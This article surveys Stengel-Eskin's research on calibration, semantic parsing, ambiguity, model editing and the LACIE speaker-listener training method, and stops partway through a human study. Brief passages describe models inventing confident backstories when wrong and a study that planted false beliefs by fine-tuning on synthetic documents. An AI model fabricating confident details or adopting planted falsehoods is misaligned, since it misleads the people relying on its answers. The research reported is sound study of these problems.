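# Elias Stengel-Eskin's research on model editing, calibration and persuasion in language models

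## Career and early work: from parsing sentences to measuring confidence

Elias Stengel-Eskin is a computer scientist who studies language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can answer questions and hold conversations. Much of his research concerns how confident a model should be in an answer, how it should convey that confidence to a listener, and when an objection should change the answer. His later papers cover whether it makes sense to edit a model's beliefs, how to train models to express confidence that matches their accuracy, and how to teach them when to give way in an argument. They grew out of his earlier work on turning sentences into computer programs, where misplaced confidence can make a machine do the wrong thing.

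### Career and aims

Stengel-Eskin studied cognitive science at McGill University, focusing on computer science and linguistics, and graduated in 2018. He earned his PhD at Johns Hopkins University under Benjamin Van Durme in 2023 with the thesis *Modeling Meaning for Description and Interaction*, then spent two years as a postdoc with Mohit Bansal at the University of North Carolina. His UT Austin faculty page lists him as an assistant professor of computer science, a post he started in August 2025. According to his CV, he interned twice at Microsoft during his PhD and has consulted for Microsoft Research since February 2025.

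On his website, Stengel-Eskin says he aims to build AI agents that can "intelligently communicate and collaborate with people and each other". He says such agents must be able to talk to one another, which includes debating, persuading and expressing doubt; connect language to images and actions; and cope with uncertainty and ambiguity. He links the last of these to safety: "Developing safe and robust agents means handling uncertainty, ambiguity, and underspecification." He expects ambiguity to matter more as tasks grow, especially where a model's output is an action.

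Stengel-Eskin gave a keynote, *Confidence-based Rephrasing, Refinement, and Selection* (Stengel-Eskin, 2024), at UncertaiNLP, a 2024 workshop on uncertainty in language processing. He began with calibration in parsing, then moved on to questions about images and to groups of models that discuss an answer.

### Measuring calibration, and training on preferences

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and average accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

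$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets four right, then gives the other five at 60% confidence and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 percentage points. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the plain average of the two gaps, 0.15 (or 15 in papers that multiply by 100).

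AUROC instead measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The six right and four wrong answers in the example make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the wrong answer has higher confidence in two, and ten are ties, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, a model that gave all ten answers 60% confidence would have an ECE of zero, because six of the ten are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing, so its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

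Neither number improves a model. For that, his later work on expressed confidence uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\bigr), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training began, so *r* measures how much more likely training has made a response *y*. The subscripts *w* and *l* mark the preferred and rejected responses. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start, both *r* values are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as *r* for the preferred response rises relative to *r* for the rejected one. Because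 it depends only on the difference between them, it can fall even while both responses become less likely. What the model learns depends on the choice of pairs. For example, preferring hesitant wrong answers to confident wrong ones pushes the model towards hesitating where it tends to err.

### Parsers that act

Semantic parsing is the translation of a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, such as a logical formula or a program. Stengel-Eskin's first papers treated it mainly as a problem in linguistics. *Universal Decompositional Semantic Parsing* (Stengel-Eskin, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first parser to predict both the structure and the graded attributes of a scheme that scores meaning on continuous scales, such as how likely it is that an event took place. A successor, *Joint Universal Syntactic and Semantic Parsing* (Stengel-Eskin, Murray and colleagues,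 2021), handled grammar and meaning together and extended the analysis to eight languages. Two other papers helped to produce language data. *A Discriminative Neural Model for Cross-Lingual Word Alignment* (2019) presents a model that matches words with their translations, and *Iterative Paraphrastic Augmentation with Discriminative Span Alignment* (2020) presents a way to enlarge a labelled dataset by rewording its sentences and finding the labelled phrase again.

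A wrong parse does little damage until a machine acts on it. In *Guiding Multi-Step Rearrangement Tasks with Natural Language Instructions*, Stengel-Eskin, Hundt and colleagues turned commands into the places where a robot arm should grasp or put down an object. If a command is parsed wrongly, the arm still moves and may do something that can't be undone. Asking for confirmation every time would make the system tiresome to use, so it should act when its confidence is high and ask when its confidence is low. This works only if the parser's confidence tracks its accuracy.

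In *Calibrated Interpretation*, which the journal TACL accepted in 2023, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) used four English datasets to check whether it does. SMCalFlow and TreeDST pair requests to a digital assistant ("Do I have anything going on tonight?") with programs, and have more than 100,000 training examples each. Spider and CoSQL pair questions with SQL database queries, and have fewer than 8,000 each. The researchers fine-tuned T5 and BART models with 60 to 770 million parameters, along with a purpose-built parser called MISO, and prompted Codegen models of up to 16 billion parameters with five worked examples.

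They settled on the lowest confidence of any token (word or symbol) in a program as the confidence of the whole program, because an average hides one uncertain step among brackets and keywords that almost any model gets right. On SMCalFlow, using the minimum instead of the average reduced BART-large's expected calibration error from 16.85 to 6.23 on a 100-point scale, and T5-large's from 18.01 to 8.29. MISO's error was about 5.5 with either method.

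The fine-tuned models were fairly well calibrated on assistant requests but badly overconfident on database queries. T5-small had a token-level expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.27 on SMCalFlow and 7.64 on Spider. To test whether the shortage of SQL training data explained the gap, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme retrained T5-small on 7,794 SMCalFlow examples, as many as Spider offers, and its ECE rose only to 2.40.

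A better clue was how confidence changed as inputs became more unusual. On SMCalFlow it fell along with accuracy, but on Spider it rose while accuracy fell slightly. The models also didn't lower their confidence enough for difficult queries. T5-large's calibration error was about twice as high on the hardest class as on the easiest.

Some of the overconfidence comes from exact-match scoring, which counts a query as wrong if it has single quotation marks where the reference has double ones. When the researchers ran the queries and compared the results instead, T5-base still looked overconfident, but much less so. These models are small by present standards, so their results don't show how well a current system is calibrated. The more durable finding is that the same model can be trustworthy on one dataset and not on another, so a single calibration score for a model means little.

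In a companion paper, *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) explored how to use MISO's confidence, which was fairly reliable on SMCalFlow. They define safety narrowly, as rejecting a wrong program before it runs, and weigh it against usability, since a system that refuses every request is perfectly safe. They compared two remedies on 100 programs that MISO had produced with confidence below 0.6. One was to reject programs with confidence below 0.40, the cut-off that worked best on validation data. The other, DidYouMean, uses a second model to turn the program back into English, shows the user this paraphrase, and runs the program only if the user agrees that it matches the request. In a variant, the system parses the accepted paraphrase into a new program, which removes typos and odd phrasing from the input.

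| System | Programs run | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Cut-off at 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| DidYouMean, original program | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| DidYouMean, paraphrase parsed afresh | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The cut-off stops 76% of the wrong programs, but also half of the correct ones. Asking people recovers nearly all the correct programs but lets through more than twice as many wrong ones as the cut-off does, partly because two different programs can yield paraphrases that mean the same to a reader. Parsing again does best overall and produces more correct programs than the parser originally did.

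People helped less when they had to choose from a list of paraphrases, correcting five wrong programs but making four right ones wrong. The judges in both studies were crowd workers reading recorded dialogues, so it is still unclear how patient people would be with an assistant that questioned requests they had made themselves.

### When a sentence has two meanings

Some of the outputs counted as errors in *Calibrated Interpretation* were valid interpretations. Asked for "the number of different series names and contents" in a table, one model counted the names and listed the contents, while the reference query counted both. The request allows either reading. In such cases, even a competent parser may have low confidence because the sentence leaves unclear what the speaker wants.

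Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, studied this in questions about images. Shown a picture of flowers and asked "What kind of flowers are these?", some people answer "daisy" and others "purple". The paper treats such disagreement as evidence that people are answering different questions, though dataset builders usually treat it as noise. It also separates these cases from ones where the picture lacks the information needed to answer. The researchers picked 1,249 examples that were likely to be ambiguous, and annotators marked 307 of them as ambiguous. After cleaning, 241 image-question pairs remained, with 1,820 answers grouped by the question they address and 629 rewritten questions.

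The team then trained a model to produce a question from an image and an answer, so that "purple" should lead to a question about colour. In a test on 100 examples, judges accepted answers from either group about equally often for the original question. When a person or the model had rewritten the question, they accepted the matching answer significantly more often than the other. Although the model had never seen the answer groups in training, its internal representations grouped the answers much as the annotators had, with an overlap score (F1) of 79 out of 100. The same image-and-text encoder without this training scored 60.

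*Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) brought the problem back to parsing. Its dataset, AMP, covers five kinds of ambiguity. The standard example is "The boy saw the man with the telescope", which can mean that the boy looked through the telescope or that the man was holding it. In logic, the first reading makes the telescope the instrument of the seeing, and the second adds a separate statement that the man has it. A parser that captured the ambiguity would give both formulas some probability.

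The models mostly failed to produce both readings of an ambiguous sentence. In the first experiment, the prompt showed how to parse the component phrases ("the boy saw the man", "the boy with the telescope") but never a full sentence like "the boy saw the man with the telescope". The researchers then counted how often both readings appeared among a model's five most likely outputs. For telescope sentences, the count was zero for all seven models. The best result for any sentence type was 15%, from the largest Codegen model on sentences like "the man drank and ate or swam". GPT-3.5 got one reading of the telescope sentences right almost every time and missed the other. People varied far more in their interpretations, with three annotators disagreeing on 38 of 80 sentences. Their preferences also changed with the words used, whereas the largest Codegen model mostly gave every sentence of a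 type the same extreme probability.

The second experiment used prompts with ten full examples and varied how many had each reading. Several models produced each reading roughly as often as it appeared in the prompt. The match was closest for sentences such as "every cow saw a dog", which may or may not be about a single dog. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that datasets should record more than one interpretation for ambiguous sentences. The success is limited, because a model that merely copied the proportions in its prompt would score just as well, and users do not supply ten examples with an ambiguous request.

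### Other early papers and collaborations

During an internship at Microsoft, Stengel-Eskin worked with Platanios and colleagues on *When More Data Hurts* (2022), which reports that a parser often gets worse at a newly added function as the rest of its training data grows. In a small dataset, a word like "boss" almost always indicates the function that looks up someone's manager, but in a large one many other requests contain the same word, so it becomes a less reliable cue. Removing those other examples largely reversed the drop, which suggests the models had relied on single words.

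In vision research, he jointly advised *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022), which found that training on images helps a model with the typical colours and shapes of things, but making it larger does not. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested how well systems that answer questions about images perform when test data differ from training data in one of four ways. The paper's own system, which carries its uncertainty about what is in the picture through each step of reasoning, beat the others on three of the four.

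His co-authored work from 2024 and 2025 covers a wider range of topics, according to his list of papers. ReGAL rewrites programs to find reusable pieces, another project trains models to generate unit tests for debugging, and System-1.x plans by mixing quick decisions with slower, explicit search. DataEnvGym is a testbed for agents that create training data to fit a student model's weaknesses, and LASeR picks the reward model best suited to each training example. VideoTree organises long videos into a tree for a language model to reason over, and CAPTURe tests visual reasoning about partly hidden patterns. GenerationPrograms uses executable programs to trace generated text to its sources at a fine-grained level.

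## Model editing as rational belief revision

At the University of North Carolina (UNC), Stengel-Eskin turned to the question of what should happen to a language model's other answers when someone changes one of them. Peter Hase led the 2024 paper *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, written with the philosopher Thomas Hofweber, Xiang Zhou, Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal. They argue that researchers had built many tools for changing answers without settling this question.

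### What an edit should do

Model editing changes a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. Suppose a model completes "Beyoncé's latest album is" with the name of an old album, and its developer wants it to answer *Cowboy Carter*. An editing method typically runs a few steps of training that make the new answer more likely after that prompt. Developers hope to use these methods to keep models up to date, fix mistakes and remove sensitive information.

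Changing a model's answer to one question is fairly easy. But the model should also give the new answer when the question is reworded, adjust whatever follows from the new fact, and leave unrelated answers alone. Earlier papers described the goal as adding knowledge while keeping the model logically consistent. Philosophers call this problem belief revision, and after decades of work they still disagree about how to solve it.

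The classical theory of belief revision is known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences. The agent accepts every new sentence. If one contradicts the set, the agent gives up old sentences until the set is consistent again, losing as little as possible. Researchers still disagree about which sentences to give up. Exact revision is also too slow for large sets of beliefs, according to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026).

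AGM deals only in full belief, whereas Bayesian theories deal in credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior credence in a hypothesis *H* and, on learning evidence *E*, moves to

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Hase and colleagues take this as their standard for how a model ought to respond to an edit.

### Why the right result is hard to define

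The 2024 preprint by Hase and colleagues lists 12 open problems, and the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) lists 13. The problems fall into three groups, which concern what an edited model should believe, how to build tests, and whether language models have editable beliefs.

The raven paradox shows why background beliefs matter. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to be evidence about the colour of ravens. How much evidence depends on how many objects one thinks are still unseen. The apple hardly matters if there are billions, but if it is the only one left, it removes the last possible counterexample. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple. Similarly, a strange answer after an edit might mean that the revision went wrong, or it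 might follow sensibly from something the model already believed. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked which was the case.

Other edits leave several possible worlds open. If a model learns from a reliable source that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it is unclear how likely the model should now think it is that Obama is American. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to our own, but often nobody can say which world that is. A Bayesian would divide credence according to the prior, so the answer would depend on the model's background beliefs. Such cases are common, because denying a true fact rarely settles what is true instead. For example, denying that the British prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't settle where they live.

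Developers also want a model to be completely corrigible, meaning that they can correct any of its beliefs, including central ones. Testing this properly requires drastic edits, but nobody knows what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese, such as what the Apollo missions would have brought back. Complete corrigibility also conflicts with other goals, because a model should doubt a user who insists on a falsehood, and developers may want it to resist fine-tuning meant to remove its safety training. A typical edit request, such as "The Space Needle is in London", has no stated source, so it doesn't indicate whether the model should defer or resist. Benchmarks could fix part of this by attaching a source to every request. Stengel-Eskin later worked on training models to resist false claims in dialogue.

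It is also unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Language models learn from text by many authors who disagree with one another, and on one view, a model simulates those authors and has no beliefs of its own. An edit might then change what only one kind of simulated author would write, which could explain why edits often fail to carry over to new contexts. Training on human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers, so it may give a model its own point of view, but how far it does so is unknown. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or the model still imitating its training text.

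Even a model with beliefs of its own can express a credence in two ways. It can give the album title "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or it can always write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Suppose a developer wants to raise the credence to 95%. Raising the title's probability may leave the stated 80% unchanged. Making the model always write "Cowboy Carter, I am 95% sure of it" pushes the title's probability to 100%, which looks overconfident to anyone who reads the probabilities. Nobody knows which of the two reflects a given model's real credence, and training on human feedback may shift it from one to the other.

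Building a benchmark is difficult even when the problem is well defined. Experts could reasonably disagree about how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous once it is known to be a vertebrate, and averaging their answers might give a figure that none of them believes. Some test items have no definite answer, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which one dataset labels as true. Most benchmarks also test how well a method replaces a true answer with a false one, although editing is usually meant to fix errors. Earlier work by Hase and others found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting errors.

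### A small world with known answers

Hase and colleagues responded by building a world simple enough to calculate the right response to every edit. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote them as short statements such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They linked the ten types of fact in pairs, so that a person's place of study affects their likely occupation and their place of birth affects their citizenship. About a fifth of the facts depend on another fact, and the model has to memorise the rest.

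The corpus is noisy on purpose. It has ten simple sentences for each fact, at least six of which give the correct answer. It also includes sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences labelled true or false. The whole corpus contains 204 million tokens. The researchers trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch, and the model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

For comparison they used a Categorical-Dirichlet model, a Bayesian model that learns by counting. It starts as if it had seen every possible answer once, then adds the number of times *n* that each answer appears in the corpus. For a subject *s*, a relation *r* and a possible answer *o*, its credence is

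$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

For a fact that depends on another, such as an occupation that depends on a university, it calculates the probability of the occupation given each possible university and weights each probability by the credence in that university.

As an invented example, suppose there are three universities, and the corpus places a woman at the first in eight sentences, at the second in one and at the third in none. The credences are 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12. Someone then requests an edit that places her at the third. The researchers treat the request as an observation with just enough weight *w* to raise that credence to 0.95. Solving (1 + *w*)/(12 + *w*) = 0.95 gives *w* = 208, so the request counts as much as 208 sentences, while the corpus has ten for each fact.

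Now suppose that graduates of the third university are politicians with probability 0.8, and graduates of the other two with probability 0.1. Before the edit, the credence that she is a politician is 1/12 × 0.8 + 11/12 × 0.1, or about 0.16. Afterwards it should be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.77. If a model names the new university but still assigns "politician" a probability of 0.16, the edit has changed the fact but not the probability that depends on it.

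The researchers ran 5,000 test cases. They edited the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Here the addition was a rank-1 matrix, which makes the method very similar to ROME, a well-known editing technique. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the Bayesian model's answer, which takes the edit request into account after the edit.

| Edits | Accuracy on edited fact, before → after | Accuracy on downstream fact, before → after |
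|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.76 |
| Edits that should change the downstream answer | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.01 |
| Edits that fix an error left over from training | 0.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.97 |

The drop from 0.97 to 0.01 shows that the edit failed to propagate. The score covers only cases where the correct answer changed, so a model that kept its old answers would score about the same. The drop is not evidence that the edit erased what the model knew, and accuracy on other subjects barely changed.

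The edited model also did not reliably label its new fact as true. The researchers measured the model's probability of completing a sentence with a given answer and its probability of labeling the completed sentence true. Across all edits, the average gap between the two grew from 0.40 to 0.52.

That gap was already large before any edit, which limits what the experiment can show. The model was tiny and had little logical coherence for an edit to preserve. Some of the incoherence may come from the corpus, where the true/false labels on simple statements are noisy but those on "not" sentences are always correct. A model that learned both faithfully would break the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The researchers also gave the Bayesian model an advantage by specifying which types of fact depend on which. They tested only one editing method and acknowledge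 that edits to a larger model might do better. The results are best read as a demonstration of how to measure propagation.

### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

*Are language models rational?* (2024), a companion paper led by Hofweber and written with Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, asks which language models are arational, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to them. A toaster, for example, has no consistent beliefs, but nobody would call it irrational, because incoherence is a failing only in something that ought to be coherent.

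For Hofweber and colleagues, whether a language model has beliefs that ought to be coherent depends on what its internal states are for. A false belief is defective, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. If a model has only learned to predict text, its states work well when they capture the text, whether or not the text is true, so the paper concludes that such a model generally has no beliefs. Its training text also contradicts itself, so coherence would make it worse at prediction. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give the states the new purpose of representing what is true, and they may then count as beliefs that ought to be coherent. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that the states represent the world. It also concedes that human feedback rewards what raters believe to be true, which may differ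 from what is true.

To apply norms about credence, one first has to measure it. The paper proposes asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?", adding up the probabilities of every way of saying yes, as(*p*), and every way of saying no, ds(*p*), and taking

$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{as}(p)}{\mathrm{as}(p) + \mathrm{ds}(p)}$$

The Minimal Assent Connection defines a model's credence in terms of its probabilities of saying yes and no. If a model says yes with probability 0.6, says no with probability 0.2 and otherwise dodges the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The definition leaves out phrases such as "I'm quite sure", so researchers can check separately whether a model's stated confidence matches its credence. The method doesn't work on a model that lies.

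The definition does not require the credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1, so checking whether they do is a test of the model's rationality. DINCO, a method Stengel-Eskin worked on later, uses this kind of incoherence to correct a model's confidence.

The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. An agent that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. Suppose, for example, that an agent has credence 0.7 in *p* and 0.5 in not-*p*. Its Brier score, the sum of squared distances from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), is 0.34 if *p* is true and 0.74 if *p* is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72, which is lower, and so more accurate, in both cases.

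This argument covers credences held at one time. Hofweber and colleagues don't think Bayesian updating applies to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. A developer edits a model from outside, and the model isn't responding to a reason. This view is in slight tension with a testbed that grades edits against a Bayesian agent. The two papers are compatible if the Bayesian answer is a target for the developer, meaning that the model should be coherent after an edit, however the edit came about.

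### The case against editing

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, had already argued that developers shouldn't rely on editing to keep models factual. Language models answer unreliably about facts that rarely appear in their training text, and two runs of the same prompt can give contradictory answers. Wikidata alone had more than 107 million notable items in October 2023, and facts change far faster than anyone could edit them into a model one at a time. Choosing which facts to update also introduces bias. Editing in a new answer doesn't help when a question has a false premise, such as which agency faked the moon landing, because the model should challenge the premise.

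Pinter and Elhadad would rather keep facts in an external store that the model consults, where correcting a fact is like updating a database. They accept editing as a tool for studying how models work. They also admit that a model may ignore the document it retrieves and answer from outdated knowledge in its weights.

Hase and colleagues reply that editing is necessary because models should be able to learn new facts over time and developers should be able to control individual beliefs. They hope this control will eventually extend to beliefs about moral values and worthwhile goals. It is hard to see how a document store could provide that kind of control. For ordinary facts, though, their reply doesn't really answer the argument about scale.

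Later comparisons have mostly supported Pinter and Elhadad. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time in tests closer to ordinary use, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) used RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it and leaves unrelated facts alone. On the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, retrieval scored 0.44, while the three methods that edit or add to the model's weights scored between 0.14 and 0.17. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for such failures, in which a local change to the weights spreads along fragile directions in the model's internal representations and disrupts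 its reasoning.

### Making beliefs spread

One of the 12 problems is that ordinary training never teaches a model how to revise its beliefs, so a few more training steps are unlikely to do it. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) trains a second network to adjust each edit so that the edited model can also answer questions that depend on the new fact. On RippleEdits questions whose answers did not appear in the new fact, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 22.4% with this method, 12.7% with the next best editor, and 22.4% when the new fact was simply put in the prompt. On a second dataset, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 17.7% in the hardest tests with unfamiliar material, so the network had learned to spread particular kinds of fact more than to revise beliefs in general.

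Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had more success by abandoning small edits. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 synthetic documents describing a world in which a false claim is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They generated the documents from a detailed description of that world, which eases the problem of many possible worlds. For a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the description can specify whether the year is still the same length.

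A model trained in this way to believe that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. For most claims, the new belief also survived four rounds of argument with another model, and the edited model often tried to persuade its opponent. AlphaEdit, a method that makes targeted changes to the weights, did poorly throughout. Beliefs in blatant falsehoods were less stable. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is strong evidence that training can make a new belief affect what a large model does across different tasks. It doesn't show that related credences change by the right amount, because the study had no Bayesian answers to compare them with.

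Other researchers test how models revise beliefs when the new information is in the prompt, without changing any weights. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 2,400 synthetic scenarios based on the AGM rules. The models nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they often changed more than necessary and dropped unrelated beliefs. Over several revisions, they also kept information that had been withdrawn. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on a single revision but got worse faster over a series of revisions. Those two models are well behind today's best, so the scores may be out of date.

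Studies of how models update their credences on evidence in a prompt have had mixed results. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families that had been trained only to predict text, and report that larger ones update more consistently with the theorem. This is surprising in models that Hofweber and colleagues would call arational, though a model can behave like a Bayesian without being obliged to. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models respond to true evidence much as Bayesian theory prescribes, but depart from it with other kinds of evidence.

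Exact Bayesian updating may not be the best policy for a model whose starting assumptions are wrong. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that rough, non-Bayesian updates often led to better task performance than exact ones, which suggests that the models' initial assumptions about the world were wrong. Hase and colleagues could get the right starting credences for the small world they built by counting sentences, but nobody has an equivalent count for a model trained on the internet.

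## Matching expressed confidence to accuracy: LACIE and DINCO

People who use a language model see only what it writes, not any credences it may have. Stengel-Eskin has worked on two ways to make the confidence a model expresses a better guide to its accuracy. LACIE (2024) trains a model to sound convincing when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. DINCO (2025) corrects a model's stated confidence without retraining it, by checking whether the model is equally confident in rival answers.

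### Training a speaker with a listener in mind

Most earlier methods tried to correct a model's answer probabilities or its use of phrases such as "I'm very sure". In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal instead tried to calibrate what a listener concludes from an answer. Listeners respond to explicit statements of confidence, an authoritative tone and extra detail, and models often supply these when their answers are wrong. Some of the details are invented backstories, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema.

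The researchers trace overconfidence to two gaps in training. A model trained only to predict text gets no feedback on whether its answers are right or how listeners interpret them. Human feedback could in principle fill the second gap, but earlier researchers found that it makes calibration worse, which they attributed to preference data that penalise hedging.

LACIE creates its training data through a game between a speaker and a listener, both played by the small open model Mistral-7B. The speaker gives ten short responses to each of 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. A follow-up prompt extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares it with the answer key. The listener then estimates how likely it would be to accept each response.

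The researchers instruct the listener to ignore its prior knowledge, but it does this badly and tends to accept answers it would also have given. They therefore replace the answer with a placeholder, so the listener has to rely mainly on the phrasing. A response counts as accepted if its acceptance probability is above 0.66, the median in the training data.

Each response is now either right or wrong, and either accepted or rejected. The researchers rank the four outcomes as follows:

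$$\text{right, accepted} = \text{wrong, rejected} > \text{right, rejected} > \text{wrong, accepted}$$

Two responses to the same question form a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO) if one has a better outcome than the other. There are five kinds of pair, and the researchers kept 2,757 of each, or 13,785 in total. One kind ranks a wrong answer above a right one when the listener rejects both, with the unwelcome side effect that a fifth of the data favours wrong answers.

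### Results with a simulated listener

The researchers trained the base and chat versions of three models, where the chat versions had further training to follow instructions. For comparison, they also trained each one on pairs of answers in which right answers were preferred to wrong ones, regardless of the listener. They then tested the models on 1,000 new trivia questions, again with Mistral-7B as the listener. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepts. The researchers calculated expected calibration error (ECE) by giving every bin equal weight and leaving out abstentions.

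| Model and training | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base, untrained | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B base, correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B base, LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
| Llama3-8B chat, untrained | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 2.9% |
| Llama3-8B chat, correctness only | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 9.4% |
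| Llama3-8B chat, LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Llama3-70B chat, untrained | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 2.3% |
| Llama3-70B chat, correctness only | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 5.3% |
| Llama3-70B chat, LACIE | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.6% |

LACIE helped the Mistral base model mainly by making its wrong answers less convincing. After training, the listener accepted about 109 wrong answers, down from 250, but it also accepted fewer right ones, 252 instead of 370. With training on correctness alone, it accepted 139 wrong answers and 258 right ones. Modelling the listener therefore led it to accept about 30 fewer wrong answers and only about six fewer right ones.

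The Llama chat models gained less from LACIE. On Llama3-8B chat, training on correctness alone did about as well as LACIE on every measure except recall, where LACIE was far better. With Llama3-70B, asking the chat model for a numerical confidence gave an AUROC of 0.69, with higher precision (0.83) and recall (0.97) than the LACIE-trained chat model. Prompting also gave a lower ECE, though the researchers point out that the prompted scores cluster near 0% and 100%, which can make ECE look artificially good for a model that is usually right. LACIE may therefore offer little benefit over a good prompt for a strong chat model.

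The Mistral base model also learned to say "I don't know", although no training example contained that answer. It abstained on a quarter of the questions, and these were mostly hard. The untrained model got 33% of them right, compared with 62% of the rest. Llama3-70B's abstentions were less well placed, since the untrained model got 47% of those questions right.

When the Mistral base model did answer, it was right about as often as before (60% against 59%), so LACIE had mainly changed how the model expressed its knowledge. Training on correctness alone raised the Llama3-70B base model's accuracy on the questions it answered from 66% to 78%, while LACIE raised it to 69%. The pairs that favour wrong answers may partly explain the difference.

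The researchers tested whether the effect carried over to other questions using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The Mistral base model's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.39 with training on correctness alone and to 0.55 with LACIE. Informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.97 and 0.90 respectively, because "I don't know" earns almost no credit for it. More frequent abstention probably explains part of the gain in truthfulness, but the nine-point drop in informativeness is too small to explain all of the 28-point rise.

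### Results with people

A simulated listener may not react as people do, so the researchers also ran a test with five crowd workers. They took 100 trivia questions, half of which the Mistral base model had answered correctly, and paired each with one answer from before LACIE training and one from after. The workers decided whether to accept the answers as if they came from a teammate in a trivia game. After the researchers removed questions whose answers the workers already knew, 79 answers from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one remained.

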